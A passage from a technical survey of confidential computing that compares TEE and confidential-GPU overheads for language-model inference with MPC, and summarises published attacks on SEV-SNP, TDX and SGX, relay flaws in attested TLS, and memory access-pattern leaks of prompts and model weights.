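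Starting an enclave takes time too. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured 1.16 seconds to attest a TDX virtual machine together with an NVIDIA H200 (Hopper) GPU. The verifier ran on the same computer and already had Intel's certificates, so a remote customer would probably wait a little longer.

Loading a large model can take minutes. For *The Serialized Bridge*, two researchers at the company Phala loaded GPT-OSS-120B, which has 59 gigabytes of weights, into a confidential B300, a Blackwell GPU. The standard loader took 287 seconds. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several encrypted channels in advance and sending the weights through them in parallel. Either loading time matters little for a service that runs for weeks, but would be noticeable for a hospital that starts an enclave to answer a single question.

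The GPU can't read the enclave's protected memory, so the processor encrypts the data and copies it into ordinary memory, and the GPU fetches it from there and decrypts it. On the B300, this reduced the speed of a single transfer channel from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. Commands to the GPU are also encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that sending one command to a B200, another Blackwell GPU, takes 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode.

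Running inside a TEE barely slows work that stays on the GPU. Matrix multiplication on the B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed.

Training on several GPUs is different because the GPUs exchange data at every step and Blackwell encrypts the links between them. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of those links by 10 to 18%, and training a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s took 13% longer.

### Language models on confidential GPUs

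Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a rented Google Cloud machine. In the table below, the Azure row comes from the Zurich team, the H200 row from Schambach and colleagues, the B300 rows from Phala, and the B200 rows from the company Confidential.ai. Each row compares confidential mode with normal mode on the same type of GPU.

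| Machine | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| H100, SEV-SNP (Azure) | Llama 2 7B, range of batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| H100, TDX (Google Cloud) | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
| H100, TDX (Google Cloud) | Qwen3-30B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| H200, TDX | Llama-3.1-8B, batches of 1 and of 64 | about 39% and 26% |
| B300, TDX | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests a second | 1.1% |
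| B300, TDX | Qwen3.6-27B | 13% |
| B300, TDX | Qwen3.6-35B, mixture of experts | 25% |
| B200, TDX | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at once, standard software | 39% |
| B200, TDX | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 requests at once, patched software | 0–0.6% |
| Four B200s, TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), 32 requests at once | about 3% |

(A mixture of experts is a model that uses only some of its weights for each token.)

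Wang and colleagues report their two losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the gap between normal and confidential speed by the confidential speed, while the table divides it by the normal speed. Schambach and colleagues seem to have done the same with their figures of 62.8% and 35.0%, because at a batch size of 64 the time between tokens rose by 35.2%, which fits a 26% drop in throughput and not a 35% one.

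The rows for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B differ mainly because of software. An inference server normally prepares the next token while the previous one is still being copied back from the GPU. In confidential mode that copy blocks the program, so the GPU is idle until the copy finishes. On the B200, this cut the share of time the GPU was busy from 74% to 57%. Letting a separate thread wait for the copy reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched normal mode. The largest remaining loss with the patched software was 6.5%, for long prompts and long answers.

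The Phala researchers recovered more than half of the throughput lost in confidential mode by changing one setting. vLLM, a widely used inference server, overlaps these steps by default. Turning off the overlap raised the throughput of a confidential B300 running Qwen3.6-27B from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 in normal mode.

The two companies blame different parts of the traffic for the slowdown. In the B200 tests, the server sent about 185 separate commands for each step of generation, and the extra 12 microseconds on each accounted for the whole loss. In the B300 tests, nearly all of the slowdown came from a few tiny copies to the GPU in each step, which took 44 times as long as usual. The models and loads differed, so both explanations may be right. In both cases the delay per step is roughly fixed, so it matters less with larger batches or slower models.

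The relative loss is therefore also larger on better GPUs. With the same software and workload, the loss in confidential mode was about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 (a smaller Blackwell GPU) and about 26% on the B300. Both companies work on confidential computing, so they have some interest in presenting the loss as avoidable, but their unpatched results are among the worst in the table.

Tests under light load can understate the overhead of confidential mode. GPT-OSS-120B lost only 1.1% on the B300 because requests arrived slowly and the GPU had spare capacity. Wang and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to Qwen3-30B until throughput stopped growing. The confidential machine reached its limit of 0.84 requests a second at 32 simultaneous requests, while the normal one reached 1.01 at 40. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point for similar machines.

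Answer length also affects the overhead, at least when several GPUs share a model. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput with 256-token answers and 1.1% with 2,048-token answers. The GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens.

If the hourly rent stays the same, losing 15% of throughput makes each token about 18% more expensive. For small jobs, a CPU alone may be cheaper than a GPU. The Zurich researchers used Google Cloud's spot prices to compare the cost of running Llama 2 7B on a TDX virtual machine and on a confidential H100. With small batches, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token. The two cost about the same at a batch size of 128. The GPU gained the advantage much sooner with longer prompts, because attention takes much more work on long inputs.

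### Models that do not fit on the GPU

These benchmarks mostly keep the whole model in GPU memory. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when the model doesn't fit. OPT-66B needs 132 gigabytes and their H100 had 80, so the server kept part of the model in CPU memory and fetched it when needed. Turning on protection cut the transfer rate from about 64 gigabytes a second to about 6, and throughput fell by up to 88.2%.

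A smaller model can run into the same problem under heavy load. A language model stores intermediate results for each conversation in a KV cache. When many people use the model at once, the server moves some of this cache out of the GPU and back. OPT-30B fits on an H100, but it lost up to 52.8% of its serving capacity at high request rates.

PipeLLM is a layer between the inference software and the GPU that hides much of this delay by encrypting data before the GPU requests it:

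1. It predicts which block of data the GPU will need next. This is often easy, because a model always goes through its layers in the same order and inference servers swap conversations by simple rules.
2. It encrypts the predicted blocks while the GPU is still working on the previous ones.
3. When the request arrives, it checks that the prediction was right and sends the encrypted block at once.

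A wrong guess can spoil more than one block, because the processor and the GPU both count their transfers and the encryption of each block depends on its number in that count. If the server skips a block, the numbers of all the blocks prepared after it no longer match. PipeLLM can reorder requests to match what it has already encrypted, or send dummy transfers to move the count forward. For models of 13 to 175 billion parameters, PipeLLM kept the throughput loss below 19.6% without weakening the encryption or changing the hardware or the inference software.

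A newer hardware standard, TDISP, would let the GPU exchange data directly with the enclave's memory instead of through ordinary memory, but the machines in these tests did not support it.

### The same networks under MPC and inside SGX

Huang and colleagues ran eight kinds of neural network and one small language model both ways, each time on a batch of 128 inputs. Their main MPC system was Falcon+. The slow network is the link of 40 megabytes a second described earlier, and the fast one carried 625 megabytes a second. The table shows a selection, in seconds:

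| Network | Inside SGX, no GPU | MPC, fast network, no GPU | MPC, fast network, GPU | MPC, slow network, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network-A (three layers) | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| Network-B (small, convolutional) | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 8.9 |
| Small Transformer | 0.56 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 321 |
| Word2Vec | 2.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 82 |
| AlexNet | 5.0 | 11.8 | 4.3 | 39 |
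| VGG16 | 32.4 | – | 49.4 | 122 |
| ResNet18 | 8.2 | – | 546 | 1,439 |

ResNet18 ran 67 times faster inside SGX than under MPC on the fast network, and 176 times faster than under MPC on the slow network. On the slow network, MPC was slower than SGX in every row of the table.

With GPUs and a fast network, MPC was faster than SGX in four of the eight rows, but these results are weaker evidence for MPC than they appear. SGX took 0.46 seconds on each of Network-A, Network-B and a third small network, although the three need different amounts of computing. Nearly all of that time must therefore be fixed overhead, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to starting the enclave. If the enclave were already running, MPC would probably lose its lead on the small networks. Its other two wins, on AlexNet and Word2Vec, depend on the GPU. Without one, MPC took more than twice as long as SGX on AlexNet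 and almost four times as long on Word2Vec.

The hardware also favoured MPC. The SGX tests used the first version of SGX and no GPU, whereas each MPC server could use an NVIDIA P100. A current confidential GPU would likely beat both on all but the smallest networks. The paper gives no reason for SGX's relatively poor results on VGG16 and AlexNet, but the cause may be the time needed to move their very large numbers of weights through encrypted memory.

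For modern language models, the gap is far larger. The confidential B200 with standard software, which lost 39%, produced 6,805 tokens a second running Qwen3-8B on 64 simultaneous requests. Ma and colleagues' MPC system needed 10.6 seconds for one 64-token input to LLaMA-3.1-8B. That is about six tokens a second, even counting every input token, so the confidential GPU was roughly a thousand times faster. Duddu and He put cryptographic inference at hundreds of seconds per token, which fits the slower MPC systems but is too pessimistic for the fastest.

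The SGX enclave is faster, but an attacker who could read everything inside it would get all 128 inputs and the model, while an attacker against Falcon+ would need to control two of the three servers. These figures also exclude the slowdown from hiding which memory addresses the enclave uses, which is sometimes large.

### Where MPC can compete

MPC's overhead comes closest to an enclave's when the computation only involves addition. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, each train a model on their own data and send only the changes to its weights, which a server adds up. With secret sharing, each client splits its changes into two shares and sends one to each of two servers, which add up the shares they receive as they did with the hospitals' patient counts. The client uploads twice as much data, or less if it generates one of the shares from a short random key.

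*PRoVeFL* (2026) reports measurements of a related design in which two or more servers combine encrypted changes. Each client's computation took 0.18 seconds with two servers and 0.25 seconds with ten, and hardly depended on the number of clients. The servers' work stayed moderate only while they avoided comparisons. The trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging to limit the damage a dishonest client can do, requires comparisons. It took 14 seconds with 50 clients and 161 seconds with 100, though adding servers reduced the time a lot.

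Protocols for plain sums are also getting faster. *The Capacity Region of Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with Uncoded Groupwise Keys* (2023) describes a protocol that took 30 to 67% less time than SecAgg, an earlier protocol for the same job, because it sent less data. The tests ran on cloud machines with 100 megabytes a second between the server and the users. Both timings assume the parties had already shared their keys.

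Enclaves also handle sums well. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* argues that they require less work from each client than MPC does, and that they make it easier to add random noise to the total so that it reveals less about any one person. Measurements of the two approaches come from different machines and baselines, so they don't show which is faster. But both are fast enough that speed is a poor reason for clients to trust a chip or a group of servers they would otherwise avoid.

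As the table shows, a fast network helps MPC with small models. A model designed for MPC can be faster still, like the drug-binding predictor that answers in under 10 milliseconds. According to *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025), a processor needs only nanoseconds or microseconds for each elementary MPC operation, so the network is often the bottleneck for small jobs. A large model needs so many of these operations that the time adds up, and computation took almost all of ResNet18's time on the fast network.

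Suitable chips aren't always available. In 2025, the Zurich researchers found production machines with confidential H100s only at Azure and Google Cloud, and NVIDIA's older A100 has no confidential mode. The choice has grown since then, but an organisation that owns older GPUs can't add a confidential mode to them. It can run MPC on them, as Huang and colleagues did with their P100s, if it finds at least one independent partner to run another server.

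## Whom a TEE asks you to trust, and how that trust has been broken

The users of an enclave depend on several things that they can't check for themselves. If Munich and Rome send their records to an enclave in a company's data centre, the secrecy of those records rests on five premises:

1. The chip's maker has designed it soundly and keeps its own keys secret. Every attestation report leads back to a root key that AMD or Intel holds.
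2. The chip's firmware has no exploitable bugs. On AMD's server chips, a small separate processor starts the virtual machine, manages its encryption keys and signs its reports, and this secure processor runs software of its own.
3. The attestation service gives the right answer. The hospitals rely on the maker's certificates to tell a genuine, up-to-date chip from a fake or outdated one.
4. The program in the enclave does only what it should, and the measurement covers all of it.
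5. The host does not tamper with the machine, which its technicians can open at any time.

Outsiders can check little of this. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), AMD publishes no documentation of how its chips protect the secret behind their attestation keys. After AMD released part of the secure processor's firmware in 2023, a researcher found flaws that included typing errors and missing checks on inputs. Customers also still trust the cloud company for availability, the identity and location of the machine and, in most cases, boot software that outsiders cannot inspect, according to *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025).

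The fourth premise can fail even when somebody has read the program carefully. Shen and Qin describe a 2025 attack in which the host added code to a protected machine's operating system through the hardware descriptions that the host supplies at boot. The boot measurement does not cover those descriptions.

Five attacks published since October 2025 test the other premises. Three use only software. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers two of these, and Shen and Qin report the third. The other two, described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), need physical access.

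| Attack | Platform | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mior (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Reading and changing a virtual machine's memory, false attestation | Firmware dated August, platform update planned for December |
| SKYFALL (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Register contents, including a disk-encryption key | Microcode dated August, platform update planned for November |
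| Milan root seed (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan, the first chips with SEV-SNP | Hypervisor, BIOS and stored firmware | The seed behind a chip's attestation keys | No action on the final step |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Operating system and physical access | An Intel attestation key, signing keys from an AMD machine | Out of scope for both makers |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX and server SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor, BIOS and one short visit | On TDX, a victim's memory and false attestation | Physical attacks are out of scope for both makers |

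### Attacks that need only software

Mior attacks SEV-SNP while the server is starting up. During start-up, the secure processor on AMD's chips fills in a table that records each memory page's owner and access permissions. A team at ETH Zurich redirected those writes to the memory of a graphics card that the team controlled. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table stayed empty, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then switch on debugging for a virtual machine configured to forbid it, and read and write that machine's memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts.

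In a second test, the team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious virtual machine, which then produced valid reports describing the harmless software. A hospital that followed all four attestation steps would have sent its records to the malicious machine.

*Mior* (2026), the XCA team's own page on the attack, calls it software-only because nobody has to open the server. The team did need a modified BIOS, but AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP treats the BIOS as untrusted, so the product should withstand this attack. The team tested only one processor, an EPYC 9135 of the Zen 5 generation, and thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable. Two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked, also corrupted this table at start-up. The team says Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked and unrelated to its fix.

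In the SKYFALL attack, from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start. By then the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state, which it leaves in its cache, and the hypervisor can recover that state through small differences in timing. *SKYFALL*, the researchers' page, attributes this partly to gaps in AMD's fixes for a related group of flaws that became public in July 2025.

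The team recovered a test machine's register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, it changed the machine's operating system to pause when the key was in the registers. A real attacker couldn't do this, but the team says a hypervisor could use an existing tool to step through the victim's program to the same point. That seems plausible, though the team did not test it.

AMD's fixes for Mior and SKYFALL reach customers through the server's manufacturer, so a machine can stay vulnerable for some time after AMD releases them. In the meantime, customers can protect themselves by checking the firmware version in the attestation report and refusing outdated machines. The third software attack removes this protection on an older generation of chips.

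Each SEV-SNP chip derives its signing key by repeatedly hashing its own secret seed, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware. Hashes are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so firmware version 10 can compute the keys for version 9 and earlier, but not the key for version 11. Someone who breaks into old firmware should therefore be unable to pass it off as new.

Shen and Qin extracted the seed itself from EPYC Milan chips, which gives them the key for every version. They first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, without technical details, to run their own code on the secure processor. They then found that the chip blocks reads of the stored seed but fails to block some attempts to overwrite protected storage, which let them recover the seed in two ways. An attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its stored firmware, which server administrators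 can do remotely.

AMD published a security brief about the first flaw in May 2026. It replied about the second in April that it did not believe any action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This argument looks weak, because AMD's earlier remedy relied on the report to show customers when a machine was running old firmware, and anyone with the seed can sign a report that lists the newest version. The first code these chips run is also permanent, so an update can't repair it. Most of the remedies Shen and Qin propose would change how the chip stores its seed or derives its keys, so cautious customers might prefer to refuse Milan machines.

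### Attacks on the memory outside the chip

The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules. Someone with physical access to the machine can put a small board called an interposer between the processor and a memory module to watch or interfere with the encrypted traffic.

The protection has two weaknesses. One is that current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result. Suppose the hospitals' enclave writes each patient's sex to one address in turn, as 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. If 1 becomes 8F and 0 becomes 3C, an observer who knows that one patient is a man can tell the sex of all the others without breaking the encryption.

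Chuang and colleagues used the same principle to recover cryptographic keys. A program that signs a message looks up values in a table, and which values it looks up depends on the key. By recognising the encrypted values, they obtained an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation on a machine that Intel's attestation service rated fully up to date. On AMD's Zen 5 chips, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it can't stop a device attached to the memory itself.

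They built the equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

The other weakness is that nothing guarantees the memory is current, a property cryptographers call freshness. Suppose the enclave stores a running total of 16 men after reading Munich's records, and 29 after reading Rome's. If the second write never reaches the memory, the processor later reads back the old value. That value still decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot detect the error, and the enclave reports 16.

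DDRop makes writes disappear in this way. The parts for the device cost $159, an attacker can install it in minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. On Intel TDX, the researchers dropped the writes that should have cleared a new page of the table that maps a virtual machine's memory. The page kept its old contents, which they had prepared to give their own virtual machine access to memory anywhere in the computer. They used this access to switch another virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success at each attempt, and then read its memory. The victim's attestation status did not change.

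TDX has a stronger memory-protection mode that blocks this attack on other people's virtual machines, but it doesn't stop attackers from forging the measurement of a virtual machine they run themselves. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD, but they forged attestations only on TDX.

Interposers also worked against older servers with DDR4 memory, and Intel (2025) summarises two such attacks on SGX. In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue built a dictionary of encrypted values, as Chuang and colleagues later did for DDR5. In Battering RAM, researchers from KU Leuven and Birmingham made two addresses refer to the same memory, which let them read and write inside SGX's protected area. DDR5's design makes that method impractical, so the DDRop team looked for another.

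Both weaknesses come from the need to protect more memory. SGX on personal computers originally protected against replayed data and did not encrypt deterministically, but it supported at most 512 megabytes of memory. Makers of server chips gave up both protections to cover up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update could not change the encryption on current chips. A future chip might do better, but nobody has yet shown full protection at that size without a large loss of speed.

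### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than stolen data

An attacker who steals one chip's attestation key can expose more data than one who reads the memory of the hospitals' enclave, which would yield 48 patient records. With the key, the attacker can sign reports for enclaves that don't exist and run any program on an ordinary, unprotected computer. Every customer who checks such a report will see a genuine, fully updated TEE and send over their data. The attacker doesn't need access to the machines those customers think they are using.

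This also means that the attacker can choose which chip to attack. If a hospital accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can forge one with a key stolen from a processor elsewhere, however well guarded the hospital's data centre is. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once it knows about the theft, but the theft can't be detected from the signatures, because they are valid.

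The same key undermines confidential computing on GPUs, because NVIDIA's system depends on a protected virtual machine on the CPU. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, Phala's software for running applications in TDX. By forging a TDX report, they could pass off an NVIDIA report from another computer as their own. They ran a language model interface with no TEE protection and still passed both the TDX and NVIDIA checks. The GPU's report was genuine, but nothing reliably tied it to the machine that received the customer's data.

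A single stolen secret can do similar damage if many machines share it. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts in SGX, gives every participating server the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key through one server's memory, without using the stolen attestation key.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Attestation can also fail even if no one has stolen an attestation key or broken the chip. In the last step of the earlier example, Rome sets up an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. Most services do this with attested TLS, which adds the attestation report to TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web connections. Attested TLS is secure only if the report and the channel belong to the same machine.

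In a relay attack, an attacker's computer sits between Rome and the enclave. It requests a report from the real enclave and passes it on to Rome. The report passes Rome's checks, but Rome's encrypted channel ends at the attacker's computer, which reads the records and forwards them to the enclave so that everything appears to work.

Attested TLS is meant to prevent relay attacks by putting something specific to the connection into the enclave's report. In the original research on the weakness, Muhammad Usama Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet examined seven ways of doing this when the enclave sends its report during the handshake, the opening exchange of messages. They used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. A later technical draft, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026),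 reports that all seven allow relay attacks.

The attacker may first need the server's private key. Sardar's message to the engineers who maintain TLS, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (2026), explains that an attestation report containing the server's public key protects the connection as long as the matching private key stays secret. Ordinary TLS also protects a connection until the private key leaks, and customers pay for attestation to get something better. The attack therefore matters even if an enclave that has leaked its key could be considered already lost.

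Several services had the weakness:

- Cocos AI, a system for running AI confidentially, was vulnerable from version 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both SEV-SNP and TDX, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697*, the US government's record of the flaw. The number belongs to Cocos AI and dates from March 2026, though most press coverage came in July.
- Edgeless Systems published its own advisory for its product Contrast on 29 July.
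- Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, put only a random number chosen by the client into the report. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed the system without finding the problem, but it had not used formal methods such as ProVerif. The researchers' timeline of vendors' acknowledgements does not include one from Meta.
- The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, had an example implementation with the same flaw and archived it in July.

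SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) attaches the CVE number to the Meta and Edgeless products, which seems to be a simplification.

The relay flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with 5.9 for Fabricked and no score for TEE.fail, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. TEE.fail has no score partly because chipmakers do not count it as a vulnerability, so the comparison is less informative than it looks. But the relay flaw is the only one in this group unrelated to the chip, so buying a better chip won't fix it.

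Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake, when both sides already have the keys that protect the data. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, propose TLSLatch, which attests where the server's temporary key came from and holds back the client's traffic until the check succeeds. Existing applications can use it without changes. Either approach seems much easier to adopt than new hardware.

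### Does physical access count?

AMD and Intel have responded consistently to interposer attacks. After TEE.fail, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans for a fix, because its published threat model for SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks. It gave the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to an attack reported by KU Leuven and others. Intel said in its own *TEE.fail* (2025) that its earlier position had not changed.

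This is a reasonable position for many customers. Large data centres have locked rooms, cameras and access logs, and an attacker who breaks into the provider's software from another country can't install an interposer. A customer mainly worried about other tenants, hackers or a careless administrator still gets a lot of protection. The French cybersecurity agency's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (ANSSI, 2025) notes the technology's vulnerabilities and lack of security certifications, but still credits it with "significant defence-in-depth".

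Companies also sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider itself, but the provider controls the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list physical threats from technicians with access to the racks, people who tamper with parts during delivery, and authorities that compel a provider to give them access. Their device requires only one short visit to the machine. Blockchain services are more exposed, since many let anyone join with a machine at home if its attestation report is valid. Chuang and colleagues found that such services had often dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work.

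One response is to check where a machine is as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues describe services that have started to verify that a TEE is in a secure cloud facility, or to accept only processors known to be in safe places. They cite Proof of Cloud, a project that supports such checks for blockchain services. An attacker could still extract a key from a processor at home, but a service that accepts only listed processors would reject reports signed with that key because the processor isn't on its list.

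*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way to prove which organisation a machine belongs to that works across different makers' TEEs. If that organisation can rule out physical attacks, customers are protected from interposers and from attackers who steer a connection to a machine they have tampered with. The paper also claims to stop relay attacks, provided that the report contains the server's certificate, because the attacker then cannot get the private key. This last claim is too optimistic, because SKYFALL took an encryption key out of a virtual machine without physical access, and a private key could leak in the same way.

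Proof of location does not stop Mior, SKYFALL or the attack on Milan, which work even in a well-guarded building if the attacker controls the server's software. It also requires trusting the cloud company again. Munich and Rome would have to believe that the company guards its machines and employs honest technicians, and perhaps that it would resist a government's demand. That may still be safer than trusting an unknown machine, but it relies on an institution's promise, much like the agreement not to combine shares that protects them under MPC.

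### What this means for the four levels of trust

How much an attack matters to a hybrid design depends on which of Liu and colleagues' four levels of trust the design places in its TEE.

At the highest level, the enclave does all the computation, which protects against malicious participants but exposes all the data to anyone who can read its memory. Küçük and colleagues, for example, used SGX to process energy meter readings and assumed that only physical attacks could break it. The Mior, SKYFALL and Milan attacks target AMD chips, not SGX, but they make this assumption hard to defend for TEEs in general.

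At the second level, designs such as Ohrimenko and colleagues' machine learning system also hide the enclave's memory access pattern. Hiding this pattern would not have stopped any of the five attacks above, because the enclave still works on readable data.

Designs at the third level don't rely on the enclave for secrecy, so TEE.fail's ability to read data would do no direct harm here. False attestation would do harm if the enclave's job is to check the messages of an MPC protocol. In the multiplication example, server B changed the product from 35 to 42 by sending a wrong number, which such an enclave is meant to catch. With a forged report, server B could run its own program in place of the checker. The other servers would think they were protected against malicious parties when they were only protected against semi-honest ones. Liu and colleagues label this level "no confidentiality or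 integrity" in places, but a design that relies on the enclave's checks does need its integrity.

The fourth level combines the others. Designers sort the data by sensitivity and give the enclave only data whose exposure they could tolerate. The harm from a break then depends on how well they sorted it, and a neural network's intermediate results can reveal more than they appear to.

Intel plans to end SGX in favour of TDX, which affects how to read the many prototypes that used SGX. A design that put a few hundred lines of code in an SGX enclave would, on TDX, also have to trust a whole operating system, although the code that handles secrets would be the same. A prototype that ran on an older personal computer would also lose its memory protection against replayed data. TDX shares SGX's attestation problems too. Chuang and colleagues found that the reports of both depend on the same Intel-signed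 enclave, whose key they extracted.

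## What an enclave leaks through its memory accesses, and the price of hiding it

A TEE hides the contents of an enclave's memory, but not which parts of it the program uses. The host manages the server's memory, so it can withdraw a page (4,096 bytes) and detect when the enclave tries to use it. The host's own programs also share the processor's caches with the enclave, and small differences in timing can show which 64-byte cache line the enclave has just used. If those addresses depend on secret data, the host learns something about the data, which is called access-pattern leakage.

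An enclave can leak information through its memory accesses even when the chip works as its maker designed it. *TDXRay* (2026), by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, recorded the memory accesses of unmodified TDX virtual machines, cache line by cache line. In its reply, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), Intel describes such observations as "architecturally permitted" and says that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak, which leaves the fix to whoever writes the enclave's program.

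Suppose the two hospitals use an enclave to run a small decision tree that estimates a patient's risk of complications:

- Node 1 asks whether the patient is over 65. If so, the program goes to node 2, and otherwise to node 3.
- Node 2 asks about diabetes. Yes leads to leaf A (40% risk) and no to leaf B (20%).
- Node 3 asks whether the tumour is larger than 4 centimetres. Yes leads to leaf C (15%) and no to leaf D (5%).

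For a 70-year-old without diabetes, the program reads node 1, node 2 and leaf B. If each of these has its own cache line, the host sees three addresses and learns the patient's age group, the absence of diabetes and the result, without decrypting anything. The host needs to know which address belongs to which node, which it can learn by submitting patient records of its own. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments*, give binary search as another example, because the search path can reveal the value being searched for.

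### Where machine learning software leaks

Language models begin with a lookup of this kind. The tokenizer, which runs on the CPU, splits a prompt into tokens using a table of known pieces of text and a table of pairs it may merge. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the letters "BPE" preceded by a space. The tokenizer first looks up the four characters, then the three neighbouring pairs: space and B, B and P, P and E. The host can't see which pair the tokenizer merges, but it can infer that it was the first, because the next lookups include the combined piece "space-B". Since the merging rules are fixed, the host can follow the same steps and arrive at the same tokens.

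*TDXRay* used this leak to infer prompts sent to a language model in a confidential virtual machine. Lee and colleagues report that the reconstructions were over 90% similar to the originals across several model families. The attacker must first send its own prompts to locate the tables, but the tables stay in the same place until the program restarts. A confidential GPU doesn't help, because the text leaks before it reaches the GPU.

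The next step, which turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding, is also a lookup. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes a spy program without special privileges that observed embedding lookups through the cache of an ordinary computer. These lookups reveal the answer as well as the prompt, because the model takes each token it generates as its next input. The answer's tokens appear in order, but the prompt's tokens appear scrambled because the model processes them together.

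*Detokenization Leaks* (2026) points out that this leak disappears when the whole model fits on the GPU, and instead reconstructs answers from the step that turns tokens back into text. Neither attack involved an enclave. But a cloud host has more control over the machine than a spy program does, so the same software would probably leak inside a confidential virtual machine too.

Optimisations can add leaks, since the work a program skips often depends on its input. *SparSEEty* (2026) extracts tokens from language-model servers that exploit sparsity by skipping calculations that would contribute little or nothing. The attack targets servers in confidential virtual machines, whose host can observe page accesses, requests for new memory and reads from disk. Mixture-of-experts models have a similar problem, because the token determines which experts run. *Detokenization Leaks* cites an attack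 that used this to reconstruct responses.

Ordinary neural networks leak much less through their memory accesses, because a matrix multiplication reads the same weights in the same order for every input. Most exceptions are in activation functions such as ReLU. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered weights and biases (the constants a network adds to its sums) from a model running in an SGX enclave with TensorFlow Microlite, a library for small devices. The attack took around 20 runs, while an earlier kind of model theft needed about 100 for each parameter. Many popular machine learning libraries have the same weakness, either in their own code or in the mathematical libraries they call.

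### Programs with a fixed sequence of accesses

A data-oblivious program touches the same addresses in the same order whatever its secret data. To make the decision tree oblivious, the program answers all three questions for every patient and records each answer as 1 for yes or 0 for no. It then reads all four leaves and computes

risk = *q*₁ × (*q*₂ × 40 + (1 − *q*₂) × 20) + (1 − *q*₁) × (*q*₃ × 15 + (1 − *q*₃) × 5)

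If the 70-year-old without diabetes has a 5-centimetre tumour, the answers are 1, 0 and 1, and the risk is 1 × (0 + 20) + 0 × (15 + 0) = 20. Another patient may get a different result, but the host sees the same seven reads. Multiplying by 1 or 0 is a form of constant-time selection, which chooses between two values without branching. Processors also have a conditional move instruction for this.

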